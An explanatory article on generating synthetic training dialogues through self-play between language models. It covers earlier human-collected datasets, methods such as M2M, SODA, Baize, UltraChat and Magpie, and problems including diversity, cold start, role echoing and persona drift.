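# Synthetic Dialogue Data from Agent Self-Play: Quality, Diversity and the Cold-Start Problem

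## What self-play dialogue data is and why it is made

Synthetic dialogue data consists of conversations generated by a computer program for training conversational systems. Today the program is usually a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In self-play, which some researchers call self-talk or self-chat, language models take every role in the conversation. One plays the assistant, the role being trained, which answers, advises or acts for a user. Another plays the user and is called the simulated user. Developers use self-play because conversations with real people are slow and expensive to collect, often private, and nonexistent for a product that nobody has used yet.

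### What a training conversation contains

A conversation in a training set is a list of messages, each labeled with the role that produced it. A system message often comes first and holds standing instructions, such as a shop's refund policy. User and assistant messages then alternate. A user message and its reply usually count as one turn, though some older datasets count every message separately. If the assistant can use tools, the list also contains tool calls, which are short structured requests, such as a function name with an order number, that the assistant writes and ordinary software carries out. The result is added as another message. Older datasets for booking systems instead label each message with a dialogue state, which records what the user wants so far (area: south; food: Chinese), and a dialogue act, which describes what the message does, such as informing or requesting.

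Developers start with a model already trained on general text, then use supervised fine-tuning to train it to reproduce example replies. For each assistant message, the model receives the conversation so far, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce −log p(reply | conversation so far), averaged over the dataset. This loss is larger when the model assigns the example reply a lower probability. The model learns whatever the replies contain, including their mistakes.

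Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of replies to the same conversation, with one reply in each pair marked as better. Direct Preference Optimization, a common method, raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. It measures both against a frozen copy of the starting model, which keeps the new model from drifting too far. A person doesn't have to choose the better reply. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) built some of its pairs by taking the preferred reply from GPT-4.1 and the rejected one from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

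In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes replies that earn a high score, called the reward, more likely. The reward can come from a program that checks an outcome or from a second model trained on human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Stored conversations serve as starting points, and a simulated user can answer the model while it trains. The reward is the difficult part, because reward functions for dialogue are hard to design and hard to measure while a system is running, as Wen, Vandyke and colleagues (2016) noted in *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System*.

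### How people have supplied conversations

The oldest way to collect dialogue data is to have a hidden person play the part of the machine. Kelley (2018), in *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, recalls coining the name "Wizard of Oz" around 1980 for experiments at Johns Hopkins University. Participants typed requests to a calendar program while Kelley, behind a curtain, interpreted what they wrote and extended the program's dictionary. After 16 sessions, the program recognised more than 90% of inputs without help. Such studies produced natural language, but only in small amounts.

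Wen and colleagues moved the method onto a crowdsourcing site. Some workers played users looking for a restaurant, others played the wizard with a search form, and each worker read the conversation so far and added a single message. This produced roughly 680 conversations in about three days for about $400. For *MultiWOZ*, Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) used 1,249 workers to create 10,438 conversations between a tourist and an information clerk in Cambridge. Labelling the dialogue acts was the hardest part. Early trials produced many poor labels, so they eventually admitted only annotators who had passed two test rounds.

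*Simulated Chats for Building Dialog Systems* (2020) estimates that a dataset of that size would cost up to $7,500 in workers' wages, compared with less than $400 in rented computing if it were generated by machine. The wage estimate is probably too low because it assumes that a worker finishes fifteen or sixteen conversations an hour.

Dialogues written by paid workers are far from a clean sample of human talk. MultiWOZ workers followed written goal cards, and de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) found in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* that they echoed the cards' wording. One worker asked for "a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese", where a real diner would more likely just ask for Chinese food. The cards also supply a workable alternative when the first choice fails, so no search for a hotel takes more than two attempts.

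Eric, Goel and colleagues (2019) had workers redo the dialogue-state labels in the MultiWOZ dataset for *MultiWOZ 2.1*, and more than 32% of the labels changed. Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ*, still found inconsistent labels in 70% of the conversations. They also found that the data were narrow, even though people had written the conversations. Cambridge was the destination in half of the train conversations, although the data contain 13 destinations. One model trained on this data filled in Cambridge for a user who had never mentioned it. The accuracy of such models dropped by 29% on a test set with unfamiliar names substituted throughout.

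Paying users also changes how they behave. *Beyond Turing* (Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) compares a paid user's conversation with a restaurant system to a real user's conversation with the same system. Both users ask for Eritrean food, and the system asks them to confirm that any kind of food will do. The paid user says yes because agreeing ends the task sooner, while the real user objects, repeats the request and explains that Eritrean food resembles Ethiopian. Training data from paid users alone would rarely include that kind of correction.

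Some researchers cut costs by having a single worker write both sides of a dialogue. *Edina* (2017) reports paying 70 to 80 cents for a ten-turn "self-dialogue", half the price of hiring two people. Workers wrote 7,708 of the conversations in *Taskmaster-1* (2019) this way. *Talking to myself* (2018) found such dialogues more coherent and engaging than two-party ones. Eskenazi and colleagues object that one person cannot reproduce how two speakers exchange differing ideas or gradually adapt to each other's words. The same objection applies to a language model that talks to a copy of itself.

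Researchers can also collect dialogue from people who talk because they want to. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) built a free fantasy role-playing game and collected 41,131 conversations between players and models. Counting only advertising, they spent about a fifth as much per message as crowdsourcing costs, and the data did more per message than crowdsourced data to keep later players engaged. But the method needs a working chatbot that people enjoy, and it yields conversations about a fantasy world.

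### Logs of real use

Logs from a deployed assistant are collected without goal cards or paid workers. Companies hold the largest collections but seldom release them, because of customers' privacy and because the data is valuable. The best-known public collection is *WildChat*. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models to anyone who agreed to have their chats published. They collected 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages from about 205,000 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. About 41% of the conversations had more than one turn. The researchers paid for the models' replies and had to suspend the GPT-4 service for some months when their budget would not cover it.

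WildChat contains much that goal cards leave out, including vague requests, abrupt changes of topic, messages that mix two languages, and prompts copied from the internet to trick the model into forbidden output. At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.46% of user messages as toxic. Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted some of the toxic messages, and that hosting the service on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, drew mainly people who work with computers.

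Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, confirmed the skew by comparing a larger release of WildChat with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among light users, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot's, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. Overall, WildChat users most closely resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Later parts of the release also contain many identical templated prompts, apparently from people using the free service as a back end for their own software. Copilot is not a neutral standard either, because it belongs to a search engine and around half or more of its conversations were simple factual look-ups.

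Dialogue data is usually called human-collected if a person wrote or spoke at least the user's side. In chat logs such as WildChat, only the user's side is human, so a model fine-tuned on WildChat learns to imitate the replies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### How self-play replaces the people

Suppose an online shop wants an assistant that handles damaged goods. The developers give one language model a persona, a short description of who is speaking and what they want. In this case, it is a customer in a hurry whose new kettle has a cracked lid and who will take a refund if a replacement can't arrive by Friday. A second model, the assistant, receives the shop's policy and two tools. The simulated user opens with "My kettle arrived broken, can you send another?" The assistant asks for the order number and calls the order system, which reports that the next kettle ships on Monday. It offers to send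 that kettle or give a refund. The customer grumbles and takes the refund, which the assistant issues with a second tool call. A filter, meaning any rule, program or model that decides which conversations to keep, then checks that the right amount went to the right order.

Ten years ago people would have done most of this work:

| Part of the kettle conversation | With human workers | With self-play |
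|---|---|---|
| The customer's messages | A paid worker wrote them | The simulated user writes them |
| The assistant's replies | A second worker, the wizard, wrote them | The assistant model writes them |
| The order look-up | The wizard searched through a form | The model writes a tool call and software runs it |
| Labels for what the customer wants | Wizards and annotators added them | The persona and tool calls already contain much of this |
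| The final check | Annotators reported errors and researchers corrected them | A filter decides, often with a language model as judge |

People have not left entirely. Somebody still wrote the shop's policy, built the tools and decided what the filter should reject.

In *Building a Conversational Agent Overnight with Dialogue Self-Play*, Shah, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues (2018) borrowed the term "self-play" from game-playing AI. In their Machines Talking To Machines system, two rule-based programs drafted conversations and crowd workers reworded them. In *Bootstrapping LLM-based Task-Oriented Dialogue Agents via Self-Talk*, Ulmer, Mansimov and colleagues (2024) used language models for both speakers, filtered the conversations and fine-tuned the assistant on those that remained.

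### Why a conversation is not a game of Go

The term "self-play" brings to mind AlphaGo, the program that learned Go from expert moves and then improved by playing against itself. Its successors learned without expert moves and still surpassed human players. Self-play works in Go and chess because the rules determine who won, so scoring a game takes almost no computation and is always correct, whatever the players' skill. The players are also opponents, so each exposes the other's weaknesses, and a strategy that holds up against the best possible opponent will hold up against any other.

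A conversation has no such rule for scoring the outcome. Ulmer and colleagues gave their assistant a fixed series of questions to work through, but they couldn't be certain whether it had asked them, because the same question can be worded in many ways. They instead measured word overlap with a reference question. On 50 conversations labelled by hand, their measure of progress correlated with the human labels at 0.67, which makes it useful but much less reliable than a game's score.

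Tasks with a checkable result are closer to a game, because software can confirm that the refund for the kettle went through. But the database doesn't show whether the assistant was rude or talked the customer out of a replacement that was in stock. The two speakers also aren't opponents. If the simulated user accepts every answer, as the paid restaurant customer did, the agents can complete a conversation that no real customer would have put up with. Without a game's rules to determine quality, something else has to judge it, and any error it makes goes into the training data.

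### Two meanings of "cold start"

The cold-start problem is most often a lack of users. A clinic that wants an assistant for booking appointments has no logs of people using one, because the assistant does not exist yet. Budzianowski and colleagues describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem between system and data. They point out that releasing a crude first version does not fully solve it, because people simplify their language for a system that understands little, and the logs then record that simplified language.

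The phrase also covers a starting model too weak to produce conversations worth training on. Ulmer and colleagues ran into this when their models, the assistant having 7 billion parameters, struggled to follow the workflows in their instructions. The researchers had to bring in another model to track progress and feed the assistant its next question. Self-play can fill the gap left by missing users only if a capable enough model is already at hand, and such a model owes its ability to a great deal of human writing. (Confusingly, "cold start" is also the name for a first round of supervised fine-tuning that prepares a model for reinforcement learning.)

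### Quality, diversity and usefulness

Whether self-play data is any good is really three questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

Quality is a property of a single conversation. The assistant's statements should be true and its tool calls should match the request, while the simulated user should keep to its goal and behave as a person plausibly would.

Diversity is a property of the whole set of conversations. Ten thousand flawless copies of the kettle conversation would teach an assistant nothing about late parcels. Coverage is the share of the kinds of conversation real people have that also appear in the generated set. Narrowing is the loss of variety relative to the human conversations the set is meant to represent. Improving quality can make narrowing worse. When Ulmer and colleagues trained only on conversations that had completed at least five steps of the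 workflow, the assistant completed more steps, but its conversations became less varied. Repeatedly training a model on model output also risks model collapse, in which the model degrades and rare content disappears first.

A synthetic dialogue set is useful if a model trained on it serves real people better than before, which depends on the model as well as the data and cannot be determined by inspecting the conversations alone. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3, on 10,000 additional synthetic conversations, some of them from self-talk. They compared its replies late in a conversation with its own replies to the same request asked alone. The late replies won 30% of these comparisons before the training and 42% after it, where 50% would mean no gap. Over the same training, the model's score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 81.3 to 72.8.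 Another language model, GPT-4.1, judged the comparisons, so the improvement does not directly show that the model serves people better.

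## What must exist before the first conversation

Every self-play method needs some preparation by people, but the kind of preparation has changed. In older systems, people wrote rules for both speakers. Newer systems take most of their behaviour from a language model, which learned it from text and ratings that other people had produced.

### Simulated users made of rules

Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007), wanted to train a spoken tourist-information system by reinforcement learning but had no conversations to train it on. They wrote a simulated user that exchanges dialogue acts instead of sentences. Its state consists of a goal and an agenda. The goal lists constraints (a bar, in the centre, that serves beer) and requests (its name, address and phone number). The agenda is a stack of dialogue acts still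 to perform, with the most urgent on top. At the start, the program turns each constraint into an "inform" act and each request into a "request" act, and puts a goodbye at the bottom.

On each turn the simulated user takes the top *n* acts off the stack, where *n* is usually small. A larger *n* makes the user more forthcoming. The program then adds new acts in response to the system's reply. Suppose the system offers a wine bar and asks about price. The program adds an answer about price, then puts a correction asking for beer above it. The user gives the correction first ("No, beer please!") and answers the question about price a turn later.

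The researchers had no data from which to estimate the simulated user's probabilities, so they set them by hand. They trained the system on simulated conversations, and its performance levelled off after about 25,000 of them. Forty people then tried the system, and it recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations. So a hand-built simulated user can get a system started. The test was fairly easy, though, since the researchers assigned the tasks and every task had a solution. A follow-up paper, *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda*, called training the simulated user on real conversations "an important next step".

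### Machines Talking To Machines, step by step

Machines Talking To Machines (M2M) uses an agenda-based user to produce a dataset, rather than to train a system directly against it. The developer supplies a task schema and a database client. The schema lists the "slots" that a request can fill, which for cinema tickets are the film, theatre, date, time and number of tickets. The database client is a program that returns the matching entries for any combination of slot values.

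A scenario generator then draws a user goal at random. For each slot, it sets whether the user insists on one value, accepts any of several, has a preference but will give way, or doesn't care. It draws some values that are missing from the database so that some requests are impossible. It also draws a user profile, which is a set of probabilities for habits such as giving every constraint at once or abandoning a goal easily. The researchers specified the range of profiles by hand.

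Next, two rule-based programs converse in dialogue acts. The user bot works through its agenda, while the system bot follows a fixed chart of stages: it collects preferences, queries the database, offers matches, lets the user revise the request and completes the purchase. A small grammar turns each act into a stiff template sentence. The sequence of acts and sentences is called an outline.

Finally, crowd workers read the whole outline and rewrite each sentence as something a person might say. Several workers rewrite each outline to vary the wording. Two more workers check each sentence against its template, and the researchers discard it if either worker finds a change in meaning. Most labels carry over from the dialogue acts, which avoids the annotation work that proved hard for MultiWOZ.

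One published booking opens with the act inform(intent=book_movie, name=Inside Out, date=tomorrow, num_tickets=2). The grammar joins each slot to its value with "is", so the template sentence begins "Book movie with name is Inside Out". A worker rewrites it as "I want to buy 2 tickets for Inside Out for tomorrow." The time slot is still empty, so the system bot produces request(time). The grammar turns this into "Provide time", and the worker rewrites it as a polite question about when the user would like to go. The user bot answers with inform(time=evening), which the grammar turns into "Time is evening" and the worker into "Anytime during the evening works for me." The system bot offers a 6pm showing, the user bot accepts, and the booking goes through. The two bots had determined every step of this exchange before the worker chose the wording.

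The whole process can take less than eight hours. Shah and colleagues released 3,000 conversations made this way, about films and restaurants.

### The comparison with DSTC2

Shah and colleagues tested whether M2M produces varied data by comparing their restaurant conversations with the training set of DSTC2, a public dataset from the second Dialog State Tracking Challenge. A transition is a pair of consecutive dialogue-act labels, such as a request for the time followed by an answer.

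| Measure | M2M restaurants | DSTC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,116 | 1,611 |
| Total tokens (roughly, words) | 99,932 | 199,295 |
| Unique bigrams (word pairs) per token | 0.067 | 0.018 |
| Unique transitions per turn | 0.265 | 0.098 |
| Unique whole outlines per conversation | 0.929 | 0.924 |

M2M does much better on short stretches but no better on whole conversations. The last row is weak evidence either way, because almost any two conversations of a dozen messages differ somewhere.

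The first two ratios need a correction for dataset size. People reuse words, so the share of new word pairs falls as a dataset grows, and DSTC2 has twice as much text as M2M. Converting the ratios back to counts gives a fairer comparison. M2M still leads, but by less, with about 6,700 different word pairs against 3,500 in DSTC2, and about 1,640 different transitions against 1,150. By the same calculation, its vocabulary is no larger, at about 920 different words against 980.

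The bigger problem is that Shah and colleagues present M2M as an improvement on Wizard-of-Oz collection, but no hidden human played the system in DSTC2. *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2014) describes paid workers telephoning automated systems to ask for restaurants with a given area, price range and type of food, so a machine produced half of every conversation. In the training set, the speech recognisers got about 26% of the callers' words wrong, partly because the researchers had deliberately degraded one of them, and callers tend to repeat themselves when a machine mishears them. The callers' changes of mind also came partly from their instructions, which told them to ask for something else when no restaurant matched. The M2M task also had more slots, including the date, the time and the number of diners, and extra slots create extra transitions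 however the data is collected.

The comparison shows that M2M was more varied than scripted phone calls to a limited machine, but not that it was varied in the way real diners are. Shah and colleagues' generator picks slot values and user habits at random, which tends to produce high counts of unique items. Real diners might mostly want a table for two on a Saturday evening. A simulator that gave equal weight to a party of nine on a Tuesday would score higher than they would on every measure in the comparison, yet resemble them less. Measuring coverage requires a record of what real people do, and neither dataset contains one.

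Shah and colleagues concede that their method produces only the conversation flows that somebody built into the simulated user. They argue that a commercial chatbot mainly needs to handle the critical cases reliably, and that people can improve it once it is in use. That is a reasonable defence of M2M as a way to get started. However, in a companion paper, *Bootstrapping a Neural Conversational Agent with Dialogue Self-Play* (Shah, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2018), judges rated the replies of an agent trained on the film conversations lower when it talked to people than when it talked to the simulated user. The researchers suggest that people may use wordings and flows that were missing from the agent's training data.

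### A language model in place of the rules

Shah and colleagues remarked that learned generative models could replace their two bots "if available", and within a few years such models were available. A large language model can play a customer from a short description, so nobody has to program an agenda. It also writes natural sentences, which removes the need for a template grammar and for workers to rewrite the grammar's output.

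The model still needs something to talk about. *SODA* (Kim, Hessel and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-3.5 produced dull conversations when given no context. Much of the difference between later methods is in the seed, the material used to generate each conversation.

Kim and colleagues started from commonsense facts, such as that a person needs to take the first step before moving closer to a goal. A program turned this fact into a sentence about a person named Madeleine. GPT-3.5 expanded the sentence into a short story in which a coach encourages her, then wrote the whole conversation between them in one pass. About 1.5 million such conversations remained after filtering. They are social chat rather than requests to an assistant.

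Kim and colleagues describe the result as fully machine-generated, and GPT-3 wrote even the underlying facts, which come from a collection called ATOMIC-10X. But the events used to prompt GPT-3 came from ATOMIC, an earlier dataset written by crowd workers, according to *CAR* (2023). People also checked samples of the output. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021), which introduced ATOMIC-10X, human raters accepted 78.5% of GPT-3's unfiltered statements, and a separate model then removed weak ones.

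*Baize* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used questions that people had posted online. It drew about 55,000 questions each from Quora and Stack Overflow and had OpenAI's ChatGPT write a conversation around each one, playing both sides. This produced 111,500 conversations for about $100 in fees. The one-paragraph prompt included choices about how the assistant should behave, such as an instruction that it should try not to ask questions. A model trained on those conversations would therefore see few examples of an assistant checking what the user meant.

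Ding, Chen and colleagues wanted broader coverage than forum questions offer. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, built UltraChat, a set of 1.5 million conversations, from a plan of what people might ask an assistant to do. The plan had three parts:

- **Questions about the world.** ChatGPT proposed 30 broad topics, then 30 to 50 subtopics for each, then questions about every subtopic. More questions came from the 10,000 things in Wikidata, a public database of facts, that Wikipedia mentions most often.
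- **Writing tasks.** ChatGPT wrote instructions for 20 types of text, then made most of them more detailed.
- **Work on existing text.** The researchers took passages from a collection of web pages and had ChatGPT write instructions for each, such as a request to summarise it. They chose the keywords for finding passages by hand, and wrote the templates that joined passage to instruction.

Two copies of ChatGPT then continued each conversation, one as the user and one as the assistant.

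In Li, Hammoud and colleagues' *CAMEL*, the seed is a pair of roles and a task. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023), which reuses the method, describes the steps. A person chooses two roles that suit the task, such as a shop owner and a web designer, and another agent can make the task more specific. The agent in the user's role then gives instructions and the other carries them out until they reach a solution. Li and colleagues wanted to avoid needing a person to guide a chat model through a long task. In their method, the person only chooses the roles and the task, and fixed prompts keep the agents in their roles.

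### Sampling from an almost empty prompt

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generates user requests without a seed. A chat model normally receives each user message between fixed markers that show where it begins and ends. *Magpie* gave Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models only the marker that opens the user's turn. The models continue text by predicting what comes next, and a user's request usually follows that marker, so they generated one. *Magpie* then submitted the request as an ordinary message and recorded the reply. Repeating this produced 4 million requests with replies.

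Magpie depends on the training that turned Llama 3 into a chat model, which used conversations in this format. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that the model retains an implicit memory of the requests in that training. It is puzzling, then, that the method also works on models whose developers excluded user messages from the training loss, since that training never directly rewarded the model for predicting them. If the hypothesis is right, Magpie does have seeds, which are inside the model and come from fine-tuning data that Meta has not released.

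The empty prompt also has practical limits. The researchers had to add written instructions to get further user messages in the same conversation, because the smaller model in particular sometimes stopped playing the user. To get requests about a chosen subject, they had to describe the chatbot's field and the questions it might receive. A clinic that wants conversations about appointments would have to write such a description.

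### What an assistant's training adds

Baize and UltraChat give some indication of how much these methods rely on the human preferences already in the model. When ChatGPT wrote a whole Baize conversation at once, the assistant's replies were short. For a later version, ChatGPT wrote each reply separately, as if a user were waiting. The average reply became about four times as long for the Quora questions and twice as long for Stack Overflow.

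Ding and colleagues argue that such differences arise because a model that writes an entire conversation loses the benefit of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which shaped how it answers a user. They support this with a side-by-side example but no measurement, and longer replies aren't always better. Still, the Baize result is consistent with their argument. Baize learned to avoid unwanted behaviour by imitating ChatGPT, so human feedback influenced it indirectly. This complicates the Baize researchers' statement that their model, unlike ChatGPT, does not rely on such feedback to suppress that behaviour.

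### What recent pipelines start from

Several newer methods have gone back to using human-written seeds. *DialogueForge* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) opens each conversation with a real first message and its reply, taken from 1,415 conversations in two public datasets, and two language models continue from there. In one of the datasets, OpenAssistant Conversations, people wrote both the user's messages and the assistant's replies.

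*PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu et al., 2026) starts with real first messages from WildChat and a similar public log, LMSYS-Chat-1M. A language model infers from each message what sort of person might have sent it, then invents a matching situation and background facts. This keeps the user and the request compatible, which is hard to guarantee when a program draws them separately. The researchers also studied 16,000 real sessions to set the simulated user's habits. For instance, they flag any user message longer than 1,500 characters as a possible failure, because 99.2% of real follow-up messages are shorter.

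Methods like these copy real users, so they work only where real users already exist. Half of the sessions that Lv and colleagues studied came from an assistant already in use. A developer with no users can take opening messages from WildChat, but probably won't find many about rescheduling a blood test at a particular clinic.

For a specific business, the preparation still looks a lot like M2M's. *Towards Scalable Customization and Deployment of Multi-Agent Systems for Enterprise Applications* (Dashore, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes a car-sales chatbot at the American bank Capital One. The simulated user receives a list of what the chatbot can do, a starting topic, the available vehicles and an invented customer profile, which correspond closely to M2M's schema, goal, database and user profile. A language model and a carefully written prompt replace the agenda and the crowd workers.

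### Counting the human input

The table shows what people contribute to each method. The last column lists the models that contribute human text and preferences indirectly, through their own training.

| Method | Schema, rules or workflow | Seeds | Prompts and templates | Rewriting by people | Human text and preferences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M | Task schema, database client, rules for both bots | Goals drawn from the schema and database | Template grammar | Every sentence | None |
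| SODA | None | Facts that trace back to crowd workers | Sentence templates, story and dialogue prompts | None | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 |
| Baize | None | About 110,000 forum questions | One short prompt | None | ChatGPT |
| UltraChat | Three-part plan of requests | Wikidata entries, web passages, generated topics | User prompts, joining templates, keyword lists | None | ChatGPT |
| CAMEL | Fixed division between instructing and solving | Role pairs and tasks | Role prompts | None | GPT-3.5 |
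| Magpie | None | None | None for a first message; instructions for later messages or a chosen subject | None | Llama 3 Instruct |
| DialogueForge | None | Real opening exchanges | Prompts for both roles | None | Several chat models |
| PersonaForge | Persona categories and rules for combining them | Real first messages | Behaviour rules based on real sessions | None | Several chat models |
| Capital One chatbot | List of capabilities, workflow of five agents | Topics, vehicles, customer profiles | Simulated-user prompt | None | Llama 3 70B and a larger judge |

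Developers often describe synthetic data as made "without human annotation". This is true of every method here except M2M if it means that nobody wrote or labelled the individual conversations, but all of the methods need some human input. Ding and colleagues say that UltraChat "does not involve human queries", which is true of the requests, though people wrote the web passages that many of those requests are about. Xu and colleagues say that Magpie runs "without any human intervention", which is true only once somebody else has built the chat model it needs.

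It also matters whether the human work grows with the dataset. A schema or a prompt takes the same work for ten conversations as for a million. M2M needs more rewriting as the dataset grows, so Shah and colleagues suggested reusing workers' sentences in new outlines, at some loss of quality. Baize falls in between. It needed no new work from people, but it used up roughly one human-written question per conversation, which the phrase "without human annotation" leaves out.

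The last column is the hardest to count, and Magpie depends almost entirely on it. Xu and colleagues report that Meta trained the official Llama 3 Instruct model on more than 10 million examples and then tuned it further on preferences. Because that data is private, nobody outside Meta can trace a Magpie request back to the people whose requests it resembles. A team working in a language that Llama 3 handles badly could follow the Magpie recipe exactly and still get poor conversations, because the recipe doesn't supply the most expensive ingredient, the data used to train the model.

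## How two agents produce a conversation and where it breaks down

Once the prompts, personas and tools are ready, a short, simple program passes messages between two language models and controls when the conversation ends. Most of the problems come from the models. Developers train chat models to answer people, but in self-play one of them has to play the person.

### The generation loop

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, published a clear version of the loop. Their program draws a persona at random from lists of ages, jobs, cities, problems and moods. One language model rejects implausible combinations, such as an 18-year-old student planning a retirement pension, and another turns the accepted combination into a short description. The program then repeats four steps:

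1. The simulated user receives its persona and the conversation so far, and writes a message.
2. The other agent, called the responder, receives its own instructions and the conversation so far, and replies.
3. The program adds both messages to the history.
4. A separate model reads the last few messages and decides whether the conversation has ended.

To write each message, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, the program draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the message is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws unlikely words. Luo and Laban used 0.7 for the two speakers, to get some variety, and 0.3 for the model that detects when the conversation has ended, to get consistent decisions.

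That model checks the user's last message for signs of closure, such as thanks. It lets the conversation continue if the user has asked a question or raised a new problem. A limit of 25 messages per speaker ends conversations that never reach a close. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) instead gave each agent a tool for ending the conversation. If neither had used it after 12 replies each, the program ended the conversation.

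The program also has to label the conversation history differently for each agent, because chat models have learned to write the messages labelled "assistant". The model playing the kettle customer needs a version in which its own complaints are labelled "assistant" and the shop's replies are labelled "user". The model playing the shop needs the opposite labels. If both models get the shop's version, the customer's model receives its own complaints labelled "user", and the most natural way for it to continue is to offer help.

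Separate histories also let each agent keep information private. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' experiments, the agents exchanged only finished messages, so a hotel agent could not see the customer's budget.

### One pass or turn by turn

A single model can also write the whole conversation in one pass, as GPT-3.5 did for SODA and ChatGPT did for Baize. This takes one request instead of one per message, and the model can steer the conversation to a sensible end. But the same model reads both sides' instructions. It has already seen the shop's refund policy when it writes the kettle customer's opening line, so the customer may never ask things that a real customer would need to ask.

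Luo and Laban prove that two separate speakers using the same underlying model, generating a conversation turn by turn, can produce any distribution of conversations that the model can generate in one pass. This is because a developer can give both speakers the same prompt and sampling settings. The developer can also give them different ones, which a single pass doesn't allow. Luo and Laban acknowledge that this shows separate speakers offer more control, not that their conversations are better. Separate speakers also introduce the risk that either will lose track of which one it is.

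### Role flipping and echoing

Li and colleagues had already noticed agents swapping roles in CAMEL. Shekkizhar and colleagues measured how often an agent abandons its assigned role and takes on its partner's language or aims, which they call "echoing". In one of their conversations, a hotel agent confirmed a room at $140 a night. The customer agent then confirmed the same reservation back to the hotel and added, "We look forward to welcoming you". In another, a car buyer offered to include a backup camera for a total of $35,000, as if it were the seller. The dealer's agent accepted, although it had asked for $1,000 more.

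The researchers paired 22 customer models, counting different reasoning settings separately, with three seller models, which gave 66 combinations. The agents acted out hotel bookings, car sales, industrial supply orders and consultations between a patient and a doctor. GPT-4o checked more than 2,500 conversations for echoing, and human reviewers agreed with it on 91.1% of a sample of 150. The measured rate of echoing still depends on which model is the judge. On one shared sample, GPT-4o flagged 28.0% of conversations and GPT-4.1 flagged 46.2%.

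In the three buying tasks, echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in at least 64% of conversations in every task, and GPT-5 in at most 10%. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 17% when buying supplies to 58% when buying cars. Models that reason step by step before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models that don't, and extra reasoning effort made no difference. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

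Customer agents echoed more than seller agents, perhaps because developers mostly train models to serve people, so playing a customer goes against that training. A model may also infer its role from the conversation instead of its instructions. In one conversation, the seller agent said its catalogue had no details of the battery cells the customer wanted, and the customer agent, a reasoning model, replied with a formal offer to sell 100,000 of them.

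Echoing first appeared at turn 7.6 on average, and Shekkizhar and colleagues link it to the growing length of the conversation. But conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so it usually began near the end. Another possible explanation is that the two sides are confirming the deal by then, and a customer confirming a deal sounds much like a clerk.

The researchers tried three remedies. Telling the customer agent that it represented only the customer's interests helped some models a little. Periodic reminders backfired. The program added them to the agent's own earlier messages, and the agent began writing similar reminders into its replies. Requiring two fields in each reply, one naming the agent's role and one containing the message, worked best. The model states who is speaking just before it writes the message, and only the message goes to the partner.

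With this format, echoing fell to 9%. However, the test included only GPT and Claude Sonnet models. It left out Gemini 2.5 Flash, which echoed most, so comparing the 9% with the earlier overall average would probably overstate the format's effect.

### Relabelling the history

Luo and Laban instead tried to correct the conversation history. Their program stores a transcript that labels each message only with the agent that wrote it. Before an agent's turn, the program relabels the transcript from that agent's point of view, marking its own messages "self" and the other agent's "partner". The words and their order stay the same. For comparison, they also generated conversations with an ordinary role-labelled transcript.

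Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations made with the ordinary transcript, depending on the pair of models, and in none made with relabelling. An LLM judge still flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, so the zero is correct only if the annotators were right and the judge was wrong. Luo and Laban say in one place that annotators checked every relabelled conversation, and in another that they checked only those the judge flagged.

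Relabelling clearly helps, but the comparison probably overstates its effect because the ordinary transcript is prone to the labelling mistake described earlier, which a careful developer would avoid anyway. Shekkizhar and colleagues' agents each kept their own version of the history, and the published code treats an agent's own messages as the assistant's. Even so, some of these agents echoed in most of their conversations. A model's trained habit of helping remains even when relabelling removes confusion over who wrote what.

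The roles in *SPASM* were also less distinct than those of a hotel and its guest. *SPASM* prompted the responder to act as an ordinary person chatting with a peer and to avoid structured advice. In the published example of echoing, a user overwhelmed by financial planning uses its second message to ask the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?"

Luo and Laban also measured persona drift, in which a speaker gradually stops matching its description. They asked the simulated user three questions before the conversation and again at intervals: what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress and what motivates it. The questions went to a separate copy of the agent, so they did not disturb the conversation. A text-embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. Drift at turn *t* is

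drift(*t*) = 1 − cos(*a*₀, *a*ₜ),

where *a*₀ and *a*ₜ are the vectors for the first answer and the answer at turn *t*. It is zero when the vectors point in the same direction.

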